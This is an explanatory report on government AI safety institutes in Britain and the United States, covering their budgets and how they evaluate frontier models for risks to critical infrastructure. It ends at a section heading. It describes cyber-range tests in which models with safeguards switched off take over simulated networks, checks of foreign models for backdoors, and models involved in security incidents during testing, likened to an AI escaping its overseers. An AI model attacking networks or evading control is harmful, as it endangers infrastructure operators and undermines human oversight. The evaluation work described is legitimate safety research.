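# Public Funding of AI Safety Institutes and the Assessment of AI in Critical Infrastructure

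## What are AI safety institutes, and what counts as critical infrastructure?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and others soon followed. The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, such as power grids, water supplies, hospitals and payment systems. The companies and public bodies that run these systems, called operators, are now putting AI into them. The authorities that supervise the operators often employ few AI specialists, so they also need the kind of expertise that governments fund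 at the institutes.

### Institutes, regulators, standards bodies and cybersecurity agencies

The British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), is one example. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, universities and the public. According to the paper, the institute is "not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for a developer's decision to release a model. Its evaluations systematically assess a system's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, without giving a pass or fail.

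One argument for doing this work within government was that developers test their own models to no common standard, and outsiders cannot verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that governments guard closely. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, the tester has to know a good deal about building weapons.

A sector regulator such as Ofgem, which covers gas and electricity in Great Britain, licenses companies, sets the conditions of their licences and can fine those that break them. A standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes measurement methods and guidelines, most of which companies adopt by choice. NIST also sponsors research. For example, MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, announced that it would run a new NIST centre on protecting US critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. A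 cybersecurity agency defends computer networks against attacks, whether or not they involve AI. In Britain, this is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the national technical authority for cyber security.

These bodies differ in what they can do when they find a fault. Ofgem can order a remedy, NIST can revise a guideline, the NCSC can warn the victims and help them recover, and AISI can tell the developer and ministers. The categories overlap, though. The American institute is part of NIST, and the European Union's AI Office both evaluates models and supervises their developers under the AI Act. AISI and the NCSC are also working together on how Britain should respond to incidents involving autonomous AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

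Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that laws need institutions with deep expertise behind them. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, after earlier laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. AISI has the expertise, with a hundred or so technical experts, but unlike the inspectors it has no law to enforce.

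### How the institutes got their names and homes

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. The Taskforce researched AI safety, looked for new uses for AI in the public sector, and worked to strengthen the country's AI capabilities. In November 2023 the government turned its safety research team into a permanent AI Safety Institute and left the other two jobs with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, stayed on as chair.

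The UK's AI Safety Institute had carried that name for fifteen months when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work would not change. In his written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he argued that the new name better matched the priorities the staff had always had.

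The AI Safety Institute's founding paper of 2023 listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of the institute's early evaluations, under the heading of societal impacts. Its renaming as the AI Security Institute closed off that line of work, at least on paper. The institute's later list of research areas still extends beyond weapons and crime to whether models behave as their makers intend, whether people can keep control of them, and how AI might sway people's views.

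AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the Prime Minister. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT and distribute its functions. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI went to the Cabinet Office together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. The AI Security Institute's page on the government website confirms the move, but the institute's own website still named DSIT as its department in October 2026. The reorganisation also created a new AI Taskforce, separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, to drive the government's overall AI strategy.

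The move puts the testers in the same department as the officials responsible for spreading AI through the civil service. That could weaken the testers' warnings or help them reach the right officials sooner. DSIT also housed both functions, so this tension existed before the move.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that the standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI nonetheless kept much of a safety institute's role. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity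 and chemical weapons. The administration also gave it a more competitive brief, which includes assessing adversaries' AI systems and resisting what the administration sees as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The list of tasks on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name can mislead, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while the centre tests existing commercial models.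 Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI", and NIST's own page lists a 2026 model assessment under the name CAISI.

CAISI has also moved closer to the centre of government, though less formally than AISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently brought CAISI's staff under one of its own offices through an informal reporting line. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), some critics fear that the executive branch could alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others expect more prominence and perhaps more money. The claim about the reporting line rests on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

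The institutes also formed an international network. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the participating countries agreed to an expert report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with AISI as its secretariat. A year later, the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Around the same time, according to NIST, the British and American institutes carried out a joint pre-deployment evaluation, a test of a model by an outside body before its developer releases it.

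### Why a fault in a pump differs from a fault in an office

Much critical infrastructure relies on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. Office systems, by contrast, handle information such as emails, invoices and staff records. The two may use similar chips and software, but they fail in very different ways.

If a software fault stops a water company's billing server, staff can restart it and restore last night's backup, and the bills go out late. The same fault in the controller that doses the water with chlorine could become a public health problem, because badly treated water may leave the plant before anyone notices, and restoring a backup won't bring it back.

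Restarting is also harder, because a turbine or pump is moving when its controller fails, and switching the controller off and on again can leave a valve in the wrong position. After a power station shuts itself down, engineers have to find out why, check the equipment, bring the generator back up to speed and synchronize it with the grid before it delivers power. Many stations need outside electricity to start, so a grid cannot simply come back on after a complete blackout.

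Industrial controllers can also be old, because operators buy them to last as long as the plant around them, often for decades. Many of the older devices were designed before anyone expected to connect them to an outside network, and they execute any command they receive without checking who sent it. The manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates years ago. Even where an update exists, installing it can mean halting the process, so operators wait for the next planned shutdown. The software industry's practice of releasing early and fixing problems later is therefore a poor fit for this equipment.

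Banks and payment systems are critical infrastructure, though they rely little on industrial machinery. Their failures do economic harm first, but like other critical infrastructure, they are hard to restart. After a midday crash, somebody has to establish which payments went through.

### Three ways AI bears on infrastructure

Operators use AI to forecast demand, spot fraud or decide which transformer to inspect next. They can also use it to defend their systems. The Cabinet Office says that frontier models helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems in two British pilots. That figure does not measure how many an attacker could have exploited.

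Attackers also use AI, so even an operator that has never bought an AI product is exposed. The institutes have done much of their work on this risk because they can measure a model's hacking skill before its release. How much warning that measurement gives depends on how soon the same skill appears in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor them. The AI Security Institute found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This leaves little time for an operator that updates its controllers only at planned shutdowns.

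The remaining route is dependence on suppliers. If many banks or grid companies build on the same few models, a faulty update, an outage or a hidden flaw at one supplier reaches all of them at once, however carefully each has tested its own product. A supplier may also be untrustworthy. CAISI's tasks include checking AI systems from countries that the US government regards as adversaries for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

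Some incidents do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026. To an operator whose systems are affected, an AI system that has escaped its overseers' control looks much like an attacker, even though nobody may have planned the attack. The British government is now considering how to cover this risk in its cybersecurity rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

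### Predictive models, language models and agents

"AI" in infrastructure covers at least three different technologies. One is the predictive model, which uses measurements to produce a number or a category. A grid operator might use one to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather and past consumption. By tomorrow evening the operator knows how far off the forecast was, so it can build up a record of errors.

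A language model takes in text and produces text. A maintenance engineer could ask one what a manual advises about an unfamiliar alarm. There is often no single correct answer to compare with its output, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one.

An agent is usually a language model with access to other software and permission to take a series of steps towards a goal with little human supervision. An operator might use one to search its network for weaknesses and write and install repairs. An agent's mistakes take effect directly, and it may take further actions before anybody checks its work. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

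### Safety and security, model and system

Engineers commonly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology instead defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack. If the demand forecast discussed earlier fails in a heatwave unlike anything in its data, that is a safety problem. If an intruder corrupts its weather data, that is a security problem, and also a safety problem if it causes a blackout. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack on the grid has not attacked the chatbot, so under these definitions the case belongs to AI safety. Yet Kyle cited this kind of risk when he put "security" into AISI's name, by which he meant national security,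 a third meaning of the word.

For operators, the distinction between a model and the system around it matters more. The department defined an AI system as the complete set-up of hardware and software through which people develop or use one or more models. A full assessment at a power company must also cover the data that reach the model, the equipment it can control, the staff who check its output and whatever takes over when it fails.

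DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, shows what examining a model can establish. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. Models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the scores more credible, though Scale also sells evaluations.

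Such a result is useful to a government worried about chemical weapons, but it would be of little help to a water company deciding whether to let the same model advise on chlorine doses. That decision depends on whether the model only drafts suggestions for a chemist or sends commands to the pump, and on whether a separate device caps the dose regardless of the model's output. A model with the same test score can be harmless when it drafts suggestions and dangerous when it controls the pump. The assessment can also go out of date if the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, even if the operator changes nothing.

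## How much do governments spend on AI safety institutes?

Governments publish figures for their AI institutes at several stages of budgeting, and money at one stage may never reach the next. In the United States, the president requests a sum for each agency, and Congress sometimes passes a law authorising up to a certain amount for a programme. The programme can spend only the money that Congress appropriates, usually for one year. In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' budgets several years ahead in a spending review. Parliament then votes on each year's money through documents called Estimates, and each department reports what it spent in its annual accounts. Ministers often announce new money months before it appears in an Estimate.

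Comparisons can also mislead when the sums cover different periods. The 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million over four years, or £60 million a year (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound). Congress granted CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. The annual ratio is therefore about eight to one, whereas comparing AISI's four-year total with CAISI's single year gives about 32 to one. CAISI could also draw on a loan in 2026, which lowers the annual ratio to a little over five.

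### Britain's budget before October 2026

In April 2023 the UK government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that later became AISI. This was start-up funding, not an annual budget, and it also had to cover the taskforce's work outside safety.

The £240 million was part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in the June 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The same settlement included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, about twice the amount for testing AI.

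DSIT (2025) later published the yearly split of £60 million in each financial year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. AISI's budget for 2025–26 had been £66 million, so the settlement was a small cut, though DSIT described it as enough to "maintain current operations". The yearly sum is also flat in cash terms, so at 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. These figures are only a guide, because DSIT reserved the right to move research money between years and to take it from programmes that underspend or underperform.

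The cut grew in February 2026, when DSIT (2026) raised AISI's budget for 2025–26 to £69 million, leaving the following year's £60 million 13% lower. In its memorandum to Parliament that May, DSIT (2026) attributed the fall to the spending review.

AISI's spending is harder to establish. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) accounted for £15.5 billion of spending across the department and its public bodies, 5% less than budgeted. The spending tables have separate lines for bodies such as the Met Office, but none for AISI. DSIT recorded no AISI research spending for 2024–25 because, it said, the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". AISI had been running since November 2023, so its earlier costs are presumably recorded under another heading. The £69 million is the best official figure for a complete year, although it is a budget rather than a record of spending.

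### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI to pay for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say which years the money covers. If AISI receives it over the three full financial years left in the spending review period, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If the current year is included, the average will be £90 million a year. Either way, the increase would more than reverse the earlier cut.

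The Chancellor, John Healey, delivered his Budget four days later. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put its funding for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. Two days before the Budget, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) had given a lower total. Both totals combine security money with support for business, so AISI's yearly budget can't be worked out from them. That budget should become clear when the government puts the money into an Estimate. DSIT published last winter's revised Estimate in February. AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office, so its next figures will probably appear in that department's documents.

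AISI's £120 million is less than a third of the £415 million in the security part of the package. The largest share, £165 million, goes to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. These credits could be worth twice the laboratory's public funding, but it can only spend them on the two companies' products, and providing them probably costs the companies less than £200 million.

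The remaining £130 million is for cyber defence, and operators of critical infrastructure are more likely to notice its effects directly. A National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre will receive £70 million to use AI tools to search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The other £60 million will fund a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences. It includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity firms, and early work on a regulatory sandbox where firms could try such agents under supervision.

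The government is therefore spending slightly more on finding and fixing weaknesses than it has added to AISI's budget for studying AI models. The two kinds of work partly depend on each other. AISI can warn that a new model is good at breaking into networks, but operators still have to know which of their own systems are exposed.

### The United States

On 23 January 2026, President Trump signed the act that funded CAISI for fiscal year 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). That fiscal year had begun on 1 October 2025, so CAISI went nearly four months without a settled budget.

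According to Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal technology spending, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in all. It told the agency to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI. Both instructions are in the act's explanatory statement. Agencies normally follow such statements, although the statements do not have the force of the act.

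CAISI has also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central federal fund for technology projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the loan covers fiscal years 2025 and 2026 and predates CAISI's present name and mandate. The loan's purpose is somewhat narrower than CAISI's, but includes building evaluation tools and testing models. IFP counts half of the loan toward 2026, which brings its estimate of CAISI's budget for that year to about $15 million.

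For fiscal year 2027 the president requested $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion. The expansion would pay for rapid tests of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. The administration wrote the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. IFP describes these models as a significant jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help.

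Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by early December 2026. The House spending bill gives NIST's main research account $725 million, excluding local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That account also pays for NIST's laboratories, so CAISI's share is not clear from the total. The bill also keeps $175 million for a NIST programme that helps small manufacturers, though the president had requested nothing for it. CAISI's expansion thus competes for money with older programmes that have supporters in Congress.

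The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $81 billion for all the departments and agencies in the bill and expressed general support for AI research at NIST. The bill was still a draft that the committee could amend.

The government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). On 8 December House leaders proposed another stopgap, which would give full-year funding only to Congress's own offices, military construction and veterans' programmes (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). NIST would still not have full-year funding.

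Under a stopgap, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate and cannot start new activities, so the $16 million expansion has to wait too. CAISI may even have less money than before, because the loan was for 2025 and 2026. Without it, the centre would have about $10 million a year, a third less than in 2026, unless NIST moves money from elsewhere or part of the loan is left over.

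### Other countries

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, or about C$10 million a year. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre opened in 2022 with S$50 million. The government made it the country's AI safety institute only two years later, so that sum was not meant for AI safety alone.

The EU AI Office and Japan's institute are harder to include because their host organisations bear many of their costs. The Office is part of the European Commission's digital department, and Japan runs its institute within a public agency for information technology. Even an exact figure for the EU AI Office would include regulatory work that AISI and CAISI do not do.

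| Body | Amount | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (as the taskforce) | £100 million | From April 2023 | Announced start-up funding, partly for other work |
| AISI | £69 million | 2025–26 | Revised budget |
| AISI | £240 million (£60 million a year) | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Spending review allocation |
| AISI | £120 million extra | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Ceiling set alongside the appropriation |
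| CAISI | $10 million | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Loan |
| CAISI | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | President's request |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024–25 | Federal budget |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Launch funding, before it became the institute |

None of these figures is a record of what an institute spent.

### What would a fully funded CAISI cost?

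IFP has estimated how much money CAISI needs, based on the tasks that the Trump administration gave it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, but would have to drop many secondary tasks. An "equipped" centre, which could do all its tasks in the plan, would cost $84 million. The president's request for 2027 would therefore pay for the limited version, with about $1 million left over.

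IFP bases its estimate on the cost of one employee. It takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the government's standard pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other running costs, which gives about $351,000 per person. The multiplier comes from NIST's budget, in which internal operations cost 1.78 times as much as salaries.

IFP then estimates the cost of four areas of work, which add up to $52 million. Each estimate is almost exactly a whole multiple of the cost per person, which suggests that these sums cover only staff. The remaining $32 million pays for support staff, other overheads, outside contracts and computing power. IFP gives these as ratios and percentages, so the amounts marked "about" in the table below are worked back from the $84 million total, assuming the overhead is 10% of full staff costs.

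| Component | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| **Four areas together** | **$52.0 million** | **148** |
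| Leadership, operations and other support staff | about $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overheads (10% of staff costs) | about $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants (10% of staff costs and overheads) | about $7.1 million | – |
| Computing power (8% of staff costs and overheads) | about $5.7 million | – |
| **Total** | **$84 million** | **184** |

IFP's estimate includes 36 support staff, more than its own ratio implies. It assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would mean 15 to 25 people for a technical team of 148. With that many, the total would be between $74 million and $79 million. IFP may have applied its ratio to leadership, operations and briefing teams separately, and it describes $84 million as an upper figure. Still, the difference shows that the estimate is not precise to the nearest million.

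Some other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. The 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's internal running costs, so the extra 10% for overheads may count some of them twice. NIST runs physical laboratories, which are likely to cost more per employee than a team that mostly works with software. IFP also applies the same salary to everyone, including administrative staff, who would earn less.

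Other assumptions probably make IFP's estimate too low. IFP acknowledges that senior researchers would cost more than the standard pay scale allows. It also ties spending on computing power to the size of the payroll, but the two need not move together. Testers have to let an agent attempt a long hacking task many times to find out whether it can complete it, and each attempt becomes more expensive as the tasks get longer. IFP also expects a finished test to run for many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, because testers learn little from a test once every leading model passes it. CAISI might therefore have to keep most of the 70 people who develop evaluations and standards on that work, whereas IFP would move some of them to other tasks.

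Since all the other costs are proportional to staff costs, a 10% error in headcount or cost per person changes the total by 10%, or $8.4 million. Headcount is therefore the most important assumption, and it is mainly a judgement about how much of the Action Plan CAISI should carry out itself. IFP concedes that other agencies could share some of the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and that much of the research on backdoors could happen outside government.

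At $1.33 to the pound, $84 million is about £63 million, close to the 2026–27 budget of Britain's AISI. This supports IFP's claim that its equipped centre would be on a par with similar bodies, although another form of the comparison with Britain does not hold up.

IFP also claims that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. The article doesn't include the calculation, and AISI's published budget implies a much lower figure. That budget, £69 million, is about 0.005% of British public spending, which is roughly £1.35 trillion a year. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending would be about $360 million. The $850 million figure would require an AISI budget of about £160 million a year, well above what AISI is likely to have even with the new money.

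A share of the national budget is a poor measure of spending on AI safety institutes, because testing a model for hacking skills costs about the same in Washington as in London, regardless of how much each government spends overall.

### Should governments spend more?

IFP bases its case for more money largely on the government's response to the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5. The White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. IFP argues that a stronger CAISI would have left the government better prepared. A stronger CAISI could also answer questions that companies cannot or will not answer, such as whether AI systems already used on classified government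 networks have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

These events do not clearly show that testing was short of money. IFP itself writes that the government had received more than a year of warnings that such models were coming. More evaluations would have added to those warnings, but someone would still have had to act on them. A larger budget for CAISI would not by itself have given another agency access to Mythos. The argument for more funding is more convincing for the detailed technical questions, which general warnings from outside government could not have answered.

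The potential benefits are large compared with the cost. DSIT cites an estimate that cyberattacks cost the British economy nearly £15 billion a year. If AISI's work reduced that by just 0.4%, the saving would cover its £60 million budget, without counting any benefit from its work on biological weapons or loss of control. But nobody has shown that it reduces losses by that much, and this would be difficult to show because AISI does not itself defend networks. IFP points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, which shows that the United States could afford the centre, but not that the centre would be worth the money.

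One argument for restraint is that an institute may be unable to use a sudden increase in funding well. AISI and CAISI compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and extra money cannot produce experienced evaluators within a few months. If AISI's budget rises by two-thirds to £100 million a year, it may have to choose between hiring less experienced people and giving more of the money to outside researchers as grants. The lack of published spending figures makes it difficult for Parliament to check how well the money is used.

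The $16 million expansion might also do more good at the authorities that supervise power, water and banking. At IFP's cost per person, it would pay for about 45 people at CAISI, or the same number of AI specialists at those authorities if their costs were similar. The specialists could examine the systems that operators install, and some regulators could order changes, which CAISI cannot. Somebody would still need to test the underlying models, though, and it would be wasteful for each regulator to do that separately.

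For this reason, the case is much stronger for the first increase than for the full $84 million. At IFP's rates, CAISI's $15 million in 2026 would cover about 43 people if it spent nothing on contracts or computing power. That is a small team to test American and foreign models, write standards and advise the rest of the government. Beyond $27 million or so, more of the money would go to tasks that other agencies, universities or companies could share, and regulators have a stronger competing claim to it.

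If Congress does not provide the money, IFP suggests that NIST could take it from its main research account. About 70% of that account's $1.1 billion is flexible, and an equipped CAISI would use roughly a ninth of the flexible part, leaving less for other research. IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation for companies and philanthropists to fund fellowships and joint projects at NIST. CAISI would still depend on appropriations for its core work, but AI developers could fund projects at the centre that tests their models, and Congress would need to decide whether to allow that.

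## What work do the institutes do, and what powers do they have?

The institutes' central task is testing models. AISI examines leading systems before and after release and publishes some of its findings. One of the better documented cases is its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave only a small group of partners access to the model, so AISI could study it before most potential attackers had anything comparable.

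### How an evaluation works

Testers first need an agreement with the developer. The public version of a closed model refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Testers therefore want a version with the safeguards switched off, and permission to send far more requests than a normal account allows. Only the developer can provide these, so AISI relies on its cooperation even when the model is already on sale. The two sides must also agree on confidentiality and on what AISI may publish. They rarely make the full terms public, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much time and freedom the testers had.

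The testers also need a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how AI would help them. For Mythos Preview, AISI in effect assumed an attacker who already has a foothold in a network, connects the model to that network and directs the model to attack. The results therefore show how far an intruder might get, but not how easily the model could trick an employee into giving away a password.

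AISI then turned the threat model into two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the AI model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Each challenge tests a single skill. A cyber range is closer to a real attack. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks, built by experts, in which an attacker has to exploit a chain of vulnerabilities. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from scouting to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

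AISI wrote Inspect, a free software package it released in 2024, to run tests like these. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scoring rule. If the model is acting as an agent, the procedure is a loop in which the model chooses a command and Inspect runs it on an isolated computer and returns the output, until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Inspect logs every step. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, including some in the United States. Sharing the software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test.

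A model's score depends heavily on the tools it is given. Without access to a command line, it can only describe an attack, and if its tools are badly designed, it may fail at something it could otherwise do. IFP notes that evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out a model's full ability. They also have to decide how long to let it try, a limit that AISI sets in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens on the easier challenges, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the ranges when it reached the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

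Flags are easy to score, because the model either retrieves the text or doesn't. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. For the ranges, AISI counts the steps completed and the runs in which the model took over the entire network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

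Ten attempts is a small sample. If the runs were independent, three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. Scores can also mislead in ways that more runs would not fix. IFP points out that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it guessed the solution or failed because the question was faulty.

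AISI gives its findings to ministers and to the developer, which can then fix problems before release. Most of this advice is private, but on 30 November 2026 the office of the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, published a letter the institute had written to him the day before (AI Security Institute, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Neither ministers nor developers have to act on this advice.

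### Results on simulated networks

AISI has since tested newer models on The Last Ones, which CAISI has also used, and on two other ranges, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security and, despite its name, does not test energy equipment.

| Simulated network | Model | Tester | Runs completed |
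|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | AISI | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | CAISI | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | AISI | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better-defended company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | None |
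| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | 12 of 12 |

The Cooling Tower result matters most to operators of physical plant. Mythos Preview failed on this range in April, but AISI cautioned that the failure did not show the model to be bad at attacking operational technology, because it got stuck in the part that represents ordinary office computing. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version completed the range a month later. The Decoder noted that no other model had done so.

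Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only once, but its result is also worrying because the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, so nobody can withdraw it. NIST reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model at hacking as of June 2026. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners partly because of abilities like these, and a weaker form of them was freely available within months.

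The models improved most clearly on Zero Energy. AISI designed The Last Ones with a route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy has no planned route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two newest OpenAI models therefore had to find ways in that the designers had not intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). This difference is very unlikely to be chance, because twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate above roughly 73%. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could still be luck.

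Speed and price also matter, because an attacker can repeat a quick, cheap attempt against many targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, so a member of the public would not get the same result simply by asking the released version.

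### What the simulations leave out

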